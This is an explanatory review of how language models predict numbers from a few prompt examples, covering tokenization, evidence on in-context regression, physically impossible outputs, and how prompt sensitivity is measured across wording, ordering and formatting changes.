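# Prompt sensitivity and non-physical outputs when language models extrapolate: evidence and measurement

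## How does a language model predict a number from a few examples?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until the network gives high probability to the word or symbol that actually comes next. This training doesn't explicitly involve curve fitting, but the model can often predict a sensible output for a new input from a few input-output examples in its prompt, the text it is given to continue. This is called few-shot prediction. It is one case of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) treats the frozen weights as the main difference from ordinary training.

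Scientists care about predicting numbers from a few examples because experiments are expensive, and they sometimes have only five data points. But a language model's prediction can change when someone only rewords the prompt or reorders the examples. It can also be physically impossible, like a negative mass. Impossible predictions are a particular worry when the model extrapolates beyond the data, because there is no nearby measurement to check them against.

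### From text to a number

Take a ball dropped from rest, ignoring air resistance. After *t* seconds it has fallen 4.9*t*² metres. A prompt with five examples and a query could look like this:

```
Time (s): 1, Distance (m): 4.9
Time (s): 2, Distance (m): 19.6
Time (s): 3, Distance (m): 44.1
Time (s): 4, Distance (m): 78.4
Time (s): 5, Distance (m): 122.5
Time (s): 6, Distance (m):
```

The right continuation is 176.4. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these tokens, not the quantity 122.5. Where the cuts fall depends on the model family. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. So "176.4" is five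 tokens in the first scheme (1, 7, 6, the point, 4) and three in the second (176, the point, 4). *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives a longer example, in which a multi-digit tokenizer splits 2718281.828459045 into 271, 828, 1, the point, 828, 459 and 045. The token "271" stands for 2.71 million there but could stand for 271 in another number. Adding one to a number can also change how many tokens it takes. According to the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi but not in Llama-3.

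The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A model that uses one token per digit therefore fixes the "1" of 176.4 before it has produced the "7". *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that such a model needs to compute only the next digit at each step and can leave the rest for later, whereas a model with multi-digit tokens has to compute "176" in a single step.

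The probability of the complete number is a product over the steps. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, built their method for reading predictions out of language models on this fact. For the falling ball,

$$P(176.4)=p(1)\,p(7\mid 1)\,p(6\mid 17)\,p(.\mid 176)\,p(4\mid 176.)\,p(\text{end}\mid 176.4).$$

With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.99, 0.3 and 0.95, the product is about 0.10. Its natural logarithm, −2.29, is the output's log-probability in nats. The last factor is the probability of the marker that ends the number. Without that marker, the probability of the digits 1 and 2 would include the probabilities of 12, 120 and 1,200, which all begin with those digits.

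Least-squares regression, by comparison, finds the intercept *a* and slope *b* that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the line *a* + *bt* and the five distances. For these data, *a* = −34.3 and *b* = 29.4, so the line predicts 142.1 metres at six seconds. The prediction is poor because the data curve upwards, but anyone can inspect the two coefficients that produce it, and it does not depend on the order of the points or the names of the columns.

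The two procedures also measure error differently. Least squares penalizes an error according to its size, while language models learn from a loss on tokens. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), a paper on predicting the strength of tropical cyclones, lists as a known limitation that this loss does not directly encode numerical distance. If the right answer is 176.4 metres, then 177.4 and 876.4 each have one wrong digit, and a token loss does not inherently penalize 177.4 less, although it is off by 1 metre and 876.4 is off by 700.

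### Prompt sensitivity and the two senses of extrapolation

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output when the prompt changes but the task and its correct answer do not. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) mentions wording, templates and even small spelling errors as triggers. These are task-irrelevant changes. So is listing the five drops in another order, which would not change a regression line fitted to them.

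Sensitivity to variable names is harder to judge. Replacing "Time (s)" with "X" leaves the correct answer at 176.4, so the edit is task-irrelevant by definition. But it also removes a strong hint that the data describe a falling body, and a careful human forecaster would become less sure too, so some sensitivity to names is reasonable. This reasoning does not justify sensitivity to row order when the rows are independent measurements, because reordering them removes no information.

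Extrapolation means predicting outside the data, which for a language model can mean outside the examples in the prompt or outside the training data. The query at six seconds lies beyond the examples, which stop at five, but it almost certainly lies within the training data, since textbooks and websites contain many free-fall tables. The reverse can happen when a laboratory measures a newly made alloy at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 degrees and asks for the value at 250. That query lies between the examples, but the training data may contain nothing about the alloy.

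It is easy to check whether a query lies inside the range of the examples in the prompt, but harder to check this for the training data. With one input variable, a query is inside if it falls between the smallest and largest example. With several variables, the usual test is whether it falls inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) recounts a 2021 claim by machine-learning researchers that prediction in high dimensions is always extrapolation in this sense. If that is right, the hull test is nearly useless for training data, because every query would fall outside the hull.

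Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave a model two points with inputs between −5 and 5, told it whether the function was a straight line or a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve), and asked for values at 40 inputs between 10 and 10,000. The predictions were correctly close to zero for the Gaussians and broadly followed the trend for the lines. This suggests that large inputs, which are less familiar and far outside the range of the examples, do not by themselves make predictions fail. However, the test was undemanding. It used only three functions of each type, the prompt stated the type, and a model told that a curve is "bell-shaped" can easily answer "zero".

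Work on transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, suggests that handling new functions and handling new inputs are separate problems. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports that transformers trained on linear functions start to handle linear functions of kinds absent from training once the training tasks are diverse enough. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) applies a stricter standard, under which a model must predict accurately at every input where the function is defined, given any examples that determine the function exactly, such as *n* + 1 points on a polynomial of degree *n*. Transformers reliably succeeded when examples and queries came from the training distribution, but systematically failed the stricter test. Both results concern networks trained on functions,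 so language models may have similar limits, but these studies did not test them.

### When is a number non-physical?

A non-physical output is a prediction that breaks a constraint known to hold. The falling ball is enough to show the main kinds.

- **A bound broken.** The distance fallen cannot be negative. The regression line breaks this bound at one second, where it gives −4.9 metres, so language models have no monopoly on the failure.
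- **A conservation law broken.** Suppose a model puts the ball's speed at 60 metres per second after a fall of 122.5 metres. Each kilogram would then carry 1,800 joules of kinetic energy, and gravity has supplied only about 1,200.
- **A wrong shape.** A prediction of 110 metres at six seconds makes a rising curve fall, as if the ball had climbed back up. The line's 142.1 metres is a subtler case. The ball would have covered 44.1 metres in the fifth second and 19.6 in the sixth, slowing down with nothing to slow it.
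- **A formula used outside its regime.** A regime is the range of conditions in which a formula is valid. At sixty seconds 4.9*t*² gives 17,640 metres, but a ball in real air stops accelerating once drag balances its weight, and falls much less far.

These kinds of error take different amounts of information to detect. A single number can be enough to show that a bound is broken. Checking energy or shape requires several outputs, because each may look fine alone. Recognizing that a formula has been used outside its regime requires knowledge of the situation, which the prompt may not contain.

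The same constraints apply when a model writes a formula instead of a number. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) had language models write laws for how materials respond to stretching, then checked the laws numerically. When one model worked alone, most of the violations it missed involved strain energy (the energy stored in a deformed material, which must not be negative), ellipticity (a stability condition on the equations), and material symmetry. When one Opus model wrote the laws and a second inspected them, adherence to the constraints reached 95%.

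The size of an answer's error doesn't show whether the answer is physically possible. An answer of 170 metres at six seconds is off by 6.4 metres, but it would normally pass a physics check because it is positive, the ball keeps speeding up, and a little air resistance could produce it. An answer of −0.1 metres at the moment of release is off by only ten centimetres, but it is impossible. A physics check would reject only the second answer, even though its error is smaller, so neither an error score nor a list of broken constraints can replace the other.

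### Evidence that the ability is real

The result that drew wide attention came in 2024. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave twelve language models 50 examples in a plain format ("Feature 1", "Feature 2", "Output") and instructed them to return only a number. They scored the answers by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between predictions and true values. On a linear task with three inputs, of which only one mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an MAE of 0.14 and ordinary linear regression 0.12. GPT-4 managed 2.26, gradient boosting 2.58 and random forest 5.32. Random forests predict by averaging the outputs of training points and so handle sloping lines badly, which makes 0.14 against 0.12 the comparison that counts. The language models also did well on curved functions, including a newly written one, a line with waves on it:

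$$y = x + 10\sin\left(\tfrac{5\pi x}{100}\right) + 10\cos\left(\tfrac{6\pi x}{100}\right).$$

Eight of the ten best methods on that function were language models.

A stricter test needs functions that nobody has written down before. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, generated theirs from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs correlate, depending on the distance δ between them. One of the study's two kernels, the squared exponential, produces smooth functions and gives a correlation of exp(−δ²/2ℓ), where ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ = 8, values at inputs 4 apart have a correlation of 0.37. With ℓ = 1, the correlation drops to 0.0003, so values that far apart are nearly independent. The other kernel, Matérn ½, produces jagged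 functions with no defined slope at any point.

The researchers drew 200 functions, picked 50 random inputs between 0 and 29, added noise to the outputs, and prompted three Qwen-3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion weights) with 0 to 49 examples in the form "X: …, Y: …". They compared the models' errors with those of two simpler methods. Gaussian process regression, given the correct kernel, predicts about as well as the data allow. Copying the output of the nearest example shows how well a model could do by looking up answers in its prompt. The Qwen models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression and well below those of copying, even with four input variables. The 14-billion model beat the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model was not significantly better than the 14-billion one.

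Beating the copying rule is weaker evidence than it seems. In the published settings, function and noise each have a variance of 0.001. Always answering zero, the average of all such functions, therefore has an expected error of about 0.036, and the copying rule cannot do better even when the nearest example is exactly at the query. Coming close to Gaussian process regression on the smooth functions, with errors that fall as examples accumulate, is better evidence. The ability also does not extend to every small model. Llama-3.1-70B beat the copying rule only occasionally, the two Mistral models did very badly, and Llama-3.2-3B's errors were larger than the whole scale of the outputs.

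The experiment also provides little evidence about extrapolation. When the examples and the query are drawn at random from the same interval, the chance that the query falls outside the range of the *n* examples is 2/(*n* + 1). That is one query in three with five examples and one in 25 with 49.

Akata and colleagues then tested what sort of function the models' guesses resemble by computing how probable each prediction would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. With one input variable, the jagged Matérn ½ kernel matched best for every model size, and the paper's abstract accordingly reports a leaning towards less smooth functions. Their supplement gives reason to doubt this. Rough kernels spread their predictions over a wider range, so almost any guess looks fairly probable under them. When the researchers analysed guesses from a Gaussian process that used the smooth kernel,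 on smooth functions, the jagged kernel still matched best. To correct for this, they treated each guess as a noisy draw, $\hat y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2+\tau^2)$, where μ and σ² are the kernel's predicted mean and variance and τ² is extra variance estimated from all the guesses pooled together. With this correction, the models' predictions matched smoother kernels better in some cases, but the preference for short length scales remained. If that preference also holds for queries beyond the examples, it matters there, because the predictions of a Gaussian process with a short length scale return to its average soon after the last example.

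Newer models do well on real data too. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one model from each of five developers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B) on 20 scientific datasets, from structural engineering to biomedicine. They report *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always answering the average. With five examples, the median *R*² was 0.346 for the language models and −0.081 for the three best conventional methods. With 100 examples, the medians were nearly equal, at 0.865 and 0.846. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not substantially improve the results.

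How a user prompts a model and reads out its answer can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. Requeima and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on the wavy line twice with identical data. The average error was 3.14 when they used the prompt from Vacareanu and colleagues and took a single answer, as that group had. It fell to 0.84 when they sorted the examples by distance from the query and took the median of many sampled answers.

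### Do examples teach the task or cue stored knowledge?

A language model may work out the relation from the examples, or it may use them to identify which relation learned in training applies and then retrieve it. The best-known support for the retrieval view came in 2022, when Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in classification prompts with random ones and found that performance barely dropped. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) reported that examples lead models to recall memorised training data, and that where examples helped, performance correlated very strongly with the amount of memorisation.

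*Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) applied the random-label idea to numbers. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on predicting used-car prices, insurance costs and chances of admission to graduate school. Random outputs in the examples made the predictions much worse, and adding more such examples made them worse still, which could not happen if the models ignored the outputs. Real variable names helped a lot with 10 examples but hardly at all with 100. Nafar and colleagues concluded that models fall on a spectrum between learning from the examples and retrieving what they already know, and that the prompt affects where they fall.

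They also objected that the formulas of Vacareanu and colleagues were either famous or close to common expressions, so models might have recognised them. This is unconvincing for the wavy line, because a model that recalled only the straight part, *y* = *x*, would miss by about 5 on average, and even Llama-2-7B got its error down to 0.84. Drawing a curve through neighbouring examples explains that better than recall does. The results on Akata and colleagues' newly sampled functions are also evidence against recall, as are those on the six datasets in Ma and colleagues' study that appeared only after all five models had finished training.

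Ma and colleagues also tested whether predictions follow the names of the inputs or the examples. One of their 25 tasks uses the bending of a beam, which depends far more on the beam's depth than on its width. They made depth and width equal in every example, so the examples could not show which input was which. The predictions then followed the names, and swapping the names pushed them towards the opposite relation in 92% of 2,500 paired comparisons. Next, they replaced examples with ones that contradicted the names. On a scale where +1 means following the names and −1 means following the contradicting examples, replacing all five examples moved the median to only −0.24. Without names, the same examples moved it to −0.86.

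This is roughly how Bayes' rule combines evidence. Belief in a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to the prior belief in it times how well it explains the data. Here the names supply the prior and the examples are the data. This description fitted four of the five models well. The weight they gave to names ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, so any general claim about learning or retrieval in "language models" would be too broad.

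*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that fits the Bayesian account poorly. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 sixty problems from university courses, each solvable with a standard formula, and let it write out its reasoning. They then added ten examples generated by the same formula. A classifier labeled whether each written solution derived its answer from the formula, and it agreed with human readers on 96% of a sample.

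| Field | Correct, no examples | Correct, ten examples | Derived from formula, no examples | Derived from formula, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

In every field, the examples made the model rely less on the formula and more on fitting the numbers. In one economics problem, it derived the market equilibrium correctly, then interpolated the final quantity between two neighbouring examples and got it wrong. The examples agreed exactly with the formula, so a Bayesian reasoner would not treat them as evidence against it, and ten of them should not have lowered accuracy in economics by 16 percentage points. This is a problem for Ma and colleagues' view that the shift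 is ordinary updating, in which the prior counts for less as data accumulate.

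## How far do predictions move when irrelevant details of the data change?

*Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) measures how far a language model's predictions move under task-irrelevant changes, such as renaming a table's columns or reversing the order of its rows. Its best-known result is an 82% change in error from renaming the variables. That figure needs careful interpretation because the predictions were already poor before the renaming.

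### A linear rule with ten inputs

The task was meant to be easy. Each output is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise:

$$Y=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\beta_i X_i+\varepsilon$$

The researchers drew the weights β once, at random between 0 and 1, and gave the noise ε a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version of the task, the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the other, they follow an exponential distribution, which produces only positive values, mostly small with a few large ones. The data were synthetic, so no model could have been trained on them beforehand. The researchers used 4,000 rows for training and 1,000 for testing.

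GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received 10, 20 or 500 of the training rows in its prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy, continuing its training on all 4,000 rows and so changing its weights. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, received 10 or 20 rows. The researchers told both models to reply with only a number, so neither could work through the problem in writing first. The errors before any edit were as follows.

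| Method | MAE, normal inputs | MAE, exponential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering the training average | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Linear regression, 4,000 rows | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Random forest, 4,000 rows | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 examples | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 examples | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 4,000 rows | 0.12 | 0.13 |

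Linear regression could hardly do better, since the noise alone has an average size of about 0.080. The few-shot errors are roughly ten to twelve times as large. That comparison flatters regression, which had 4,000 rows to learn from, but a fairer one is still bad for GPT-4o-mini. With normal inputs and no intercept, regression on *n* examples with *p* inputs has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right),$$

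where σ² is the variance of the noise. For 20 examples and ten inputs this is 0.01 × (1 + 10/9), or 0.021, which corresponds to an MAE of about 0.12. GPT-4o-mini's was 0.93 with 20 examples, and 480 more did not improve it. With only ten examples the formula breaks down, because ten noisy points barely determine ten weights, and some of the error in that setting is nobody's fault.

The number of inputs may explain much of this. All ten inputs matter here, whereas only one of three mattered in the experiment by Vacareanu and colleagues, where Claude 3 Opus nearly matched regression. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, found a similar weakness in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had to classify rows in a single pass without tools. They mixed the columns of 31 datasets at random into tables of different widths. Claude was the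 only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the tables grew wider, and from about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than always naming the most common class. It could still find and copy one designated column among 60, so it apparently reads wide tables well enough but fails to combine their columns.

### Five edits and one formula

Liu and colleagues then made five task-irrelevant changes, one at a time:

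- **Variable names.** "X0" to "X9" became "First_Variable" to "Tenth_Variable".
- **Variable order.** The ten columns changed places, in the same way for every row.
- **Digits.** Values had 10 decimal places instead of 15.
- **Format.** Sentences such as "A data point has X0 …" became JSON, a notation that pairs each name with its value.
- **Row order.** The examples appeared in reverse. For the fine-tuned model, the counterpart was a new random seed, which shuffles the training rows differently.

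They defined sensitivity as the relative change in MAE:

$$\text{Sensitivity}=\frac{|\text{MAE}_{\text{before}}-\text{MAE}_{\text{after}}|}{\text{MAE}_{\text{before}}}\times 100\%$$

For GPT-4o-mini with normal inputs, Liu and colleagues report these values:

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
| Variable order | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
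| Digits | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Format | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Row order | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The 82% change came from the exponential inputs with 10 examples. On the same inputs, renaming the variables changed the error by 40% with 20 examples, 6% with 500 and 2% after fine-tuning. The formula drops the sign of the change, but the error probably rose. An 82% fall from 0.87 would give 0.16, close to the fine-tuned model's error, which is hard to believe with 10 examples. An 82% rise would give 1.59, the error of always predicting the average, so the new names seem to have removed whatever GPT-4o-mini had gained from the examples.

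These percentages are also relative to very different baseline errors. The 24% format effect after fine-tuning is a change of 0.03 in MAE, while the 82% effect is a change of 0.72. With 20 examples, discarding all input digits after the tenth decimal place changed the error by 5.7%, or about 0.05, although the inputs changed by less than a billionth.

Some conventional methods also depend on chance. To measure how much, the researchers trained random forests on 100 simulated datasets. Reversing the rows changed the MAE by 0.15% on average, and changing the random seed changed it by 0.14%. The changes in the few-shot results were far larger. The fine-tuned model looks better when compared with its own seed variation. With normal inputs, a new seed changed its error by 5.1%, which is more than renaming, reordering columns or rounding did, and only changing the format had a larger effect.

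The results for TabPFN, a model built for tables and discussed below, are evidence against the idea that few-shot predictions are fragile simply because ten examples provide little information about ten weights. With ten exponential examples, TabPFN's average MAE was 1.05, worse than GPT-4o-mini's, yet reordering the rows changed that error by less than 1%.

The effects of two edits did not add up when the edits were combined, and the effect of one did not predict the effect of both. With exponential inputs and 10 examples, shuffling the columns changed the error by 1.4%, while shuffling them and switching to JSON changed it by 8.4%. With 20 examples, the shuffle alone changed the error by 8.6% and the combination by only 1.5%.

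Liu and colleagues also added a sentence to the reversed prompts saying that the examples were in no particular order. With ten examples of exponential inputs, reversal alone had raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48, and adding the sentence lowered it to 1.26. With 20 examples, reversal had raised the error from 0.77 to 1.02, and the sentence lowered it to 0.89. With 500, where reversal had hardly mattered, the sentence made the error slightly worse. The sentence removed about a third of the added error with ten examples and about half with 20, so Liu and colleagues' description of it as clearly ineffective seems too harsh for those two settings. But they compared the reversed prompt containing the sentence with an original prompt that lacked it. Testing whether the sentence makes a model insensitive to order would require adding it to both.

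The exact size of the few-shot numbers is uncertain, because all 1,000 test cases in a setting share the same ten or 20 examples, and a different draw might have given a different percentage. TabPFN needed little enough compute to run on 100 simulated datasets, and its MAE with ten examples had a standard deviation of 0.28 across them. The 82% shows that a meaningless renaming can ruin a small model's predictions, but it may not be the typical effect. Reversal is also not necessarily the worst ordering, since ten examples can appear in 3,628,800 orders. *The Power of Order* (2026), which studies questions about tables, points out that finding the most damaging order exactly is computationally intractable.

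### Equal errors, different predictions

A sensitivity of zero doesn't mean that the predictions stayed the same. Suppose three alloys have true strengths of 5, 6 and 7, and two versions of a prompt produce these answers:

| | Alloy 1 | Alloy 2 | Alloy 3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| Prompt A | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 4 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

The MAE is 1 for both prompts, so the formula gives 0%. But the two prompts' predictions differ by 2 for every alloy, and an engineer looking for the strongest alloy would choose alloy 2 with prompt A and alloy 3 with prompt B.

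Liu and colleagues therefore also compared predictions case by case. Even when software always picks the most probable token, GPT-4o-mini can give slightly different answers to an identical prompt, for instance because two tokens tie. So they ran every setting twice without any edit. For each test case they computed two gaps:

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}}=|\hat y_{\text{run 1}}-\hat y_{\text{run 2}}|,\qquad \Delta_{\text{change}}=|\hat y_{\text{run 1}}-\hat y_{\text{edited}}|$$

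One-sided paired *t*-tests over the 1,000 cases showed that the second gap was larger on average, at the 0.001 level, in all but two settings. Both exceptions involved the fine-tuned model with normal inputs, one after renaming and the other after rounding.

This result includes a real instance of the alloy problem. With 20 normal examples, shuffling the columns changed the MAE by less than 0.1%, yet individual predictions moved more than they did between identical runs, and the difference was statistically significant. However, a test with 1,000 pairs can detect very small differences, so significance does not show how far a typical prediction moved. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) uses the same kind of control, repeating runs with the same ordering to separate order effects from chance in models that also accept images.

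### Uneven attention to the examples

Llama-3-8B was somewhat more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, with an MAE of 0.79 for ten exponential examples and 0.68 for 20. It was also steadier, since no edit changed its error by more than 10%, and renaming changed it by 3% and 1%. Identical runs gave identical answers, so none of these differences come from random variation between runs. However, the two models received different prompts, so the results do not establish that Llama-3-8B handles names better. GPT-4o-mini received its examples as a list of sentences, while Llama-3-8B received them as earlier exchanges in a chat, each consisting of a question and a numerical reply.

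Llama's weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could examine its attention scores, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. For each example, they added up the scores from the predicted number's tokens to all the tokens of that example, then divided by the number of predicted tokens. If position were irrelevant, each example should receive about the same total over many test cases, but the totals formed a U, with the first and last examples receiving more attention than those in the middle. The same shape appeared inside each example, for both names and values. It persisted when the researchers shuffled the columns, so it depends on position and not on the importance of particular variables.

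They offer this as a partial explanation, and it is at most partial. If the U were perfectly symmetrical, reversing the examples would not change their weights, because each example would move to a position with the same weight as before. The effect of reversal therefore requires a lopsided U or some other cause. Uneven attention to positions also can't explain why renaming matters, since the names stay in the same positions. The attention scores come from Llama-3-8B, but the largest sensitivities are in GPT-4o-mini, whose attention nobody outside OpenAI can inspect.

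### A model built for tables

TabPFN is a transformer that takes a table of numbers directly, without any text around it. Its developers trained it on synthetic tables and designed its attention to run along both rows and columns, partly so that order would not matter. It accepts no variable names. In 100 repetitions with exponential inputs, Liu and colleagues found the following averages:

| | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | 4,000 examples |
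|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Variable order | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Digits | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Row order | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Unlike GPT-4o-mini, TabPFN made good use of 500 examples. Its sensitivities are small, but Liu and colleagues still consider them a problem. They compare such a model to a calculator whose sum depends on the order of the numbers, and conclude that robustness generally cannot be guaranteed. The comparison does not fully support their objection, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results. A long sum can therefore differ in its last digits when the order changes, and people accept this because the difference is tiny. Whether a sensitivity of 0.2% is acceptable depends on the use.

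Later work also weakens the claim that insensitivity to order can't be guaranteed. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, traced the order sensitivity of TabPFN's second version to a few specific components. One is a matrix of weights that marks each column's position. The model groups columns into pairs, and with this matrix set to zero, swapping columns within a pair or reordering the pairs left predictions exactly the same. Accuracy on their classification benchmark did not change. Another component is a signature that the model attaches to rows, which users can also switch off without losing accuracy. This signature probably explains why Liu and colleagues saw small row effects in a model that *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) describes as unaffected by row order by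 design. A competing model, Mitra, has no position markers, and reordering rows or columns shifted its predicted probabilities by 0.3% or less on average. These fixes depend on the model treating its input as a table, whereas a general language model receives a string of text, in which order usually carries meaning.

### Do newer models behave better?

Liu and colleagues tested small models from 2024 on synthetic data that followed a linear rule, without having the models write out their reasoning. The closest thing to a replication on models from 2026 is a classification study. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and the older Llama-3.3-70B to classify 3,481 rows from ten datasets. They rewrote each request in several ways that preserved its content, and also repeated the request unchanged to see how often the answers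 changed anyway.

When Zhang and colleagues turned rows from bare lists of values into sentences, JSON or another layout, 12% to 21% of the classifications changed, depending on the model and layout. For the models with public weights, this was about ten times the rate of change between identical requests. Shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15% to 23% of classifications. At least one of six such rewrites changed 32% of Qwen3.8-27B's decisions and 43% of GPT-6 Luna's, but they ran GPT-6 Luna with random sampling, so part of its figure is due to chance. Changing only how 16 labelled examples appeared in the prompt changed 14% of GPT-6 Luna's answers, close to its rate for identical requests.

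Meanwhile, the overall score changed by less than one point for some models and by at most seven for any model. The changed decisions were mostly borderline cases, about as likely to be right before the rewrite as after it. This is the same problem as in the alloy example, but on real data and with newer models, and a benchmark score would mostly not show it.

Training removed some of the sensitivity in this study. Clef and Kev-27B are versions of Qwen3.8-27B that were trained further to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Renaming or reordering the permitted answers changed at most 8% of their classifications, compared with 14% to 30% for the two language models with public weights. But rewriting the table changed about as many of their decisions as it did for the original Qwen model.

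These results don't settle what happens when a strong model reasons first, because the language models in the study wrote fewer than six tokens per row, which left no room for reasoning. Garnelo and Czarnecki's result on rounding is more encouraging. They found that Claude Opus 4.6 was equally accurate on average with one, four or eight decimal places, though individual answers may still have changed.

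The best recent evidence for regression comes from a study of variable names in 20 scientific datasets by Ma and colleagues. Compared with no names, real names raised the median *R*² of five recent models by 0.34 with five examples and by 0.04 with 100. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns left a gain of only 0.05, and names from an unrelated field lowered *R*² by 0.06, so these models were responding to what the names meant. Meaning cannot explain the GPT-4o-mini result, because "X0" and "First_Variable" mean equally little, and Ma and colleagues did not test swapping one meaningless name for another. They also kept the examples in a fixed order, so their results don't show whether reversing the rows still changes newer models' predictions.

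## How is prompt sensitivity measured, and how much of it comes from the scoring?

Most research on prompt sensitivity tests models on questions with right and wrong answers, using many templates. A template is a fixed wording with a gap for the question, such as "Reply with the letter of the correct option". Researchers then turn thousands of answers into a measure of sensitivity, and their scoring method can make a model look less or more sensitive than it is.

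### Accuracy across templates

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if a model answers question *j* correctly with template *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. With *J* questions, the accuracy of template *i* is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}Y_{ij}$$

The simplest measures of sensitivity are the range of these accuracies (the highest minus the lowest) and their standard deviation. Melanie Sclar and colleagues used the range in FormatSpread, a 2023 method for comparing prompt formats, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in open models. Soon afterwards, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues found that model rankings also changed with the template, and proposed averaging over many templates.

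The range grows with the number of templates. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 3.3 standard deviations with 12 templates and 5.0 with 100, so ranges from different studies are often not comparable.

To measure how stable a ranking is, researchers rank *K* models under two templates and compute Spearman's rank correlation, where $d_k$ is the change in model *k*'s rank:

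$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With four models, swapping two adjacent models gives 0.8. A low value may only mean that the models are about equally good, since small changes then reorder them.

Like the comparison of MAEs in the previous section, all these measures can miss changes in individual answers. If one template gets the first 50 of 100 questions right and another gets the other 50 right, the range is zero. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, therefore compare templates question by question. Their PromptSensiScore (PSS) averages the disagreement over all pairs of the *I* templates:

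$$\text{PSS}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{\binom{I}{2}}\sum_{i<i'}|Y_{ij}-Y_{i'j}|$$

For right-or-wrong questions, the PSS is the chance that two randomly chosen templates disagree on whether the model gets a random question right. It is 1 in the example above. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if its PSS is below 0.1. In their tests on four Qwen1.5 models, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the PSS, and the first example helped most.

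A model can just reach that threshold and still have a wide range on a small test. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models with 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. For most models, the range of scores across templates within a subject was around 10 points on average. The range was much smaller when scores were averaged over all subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template.

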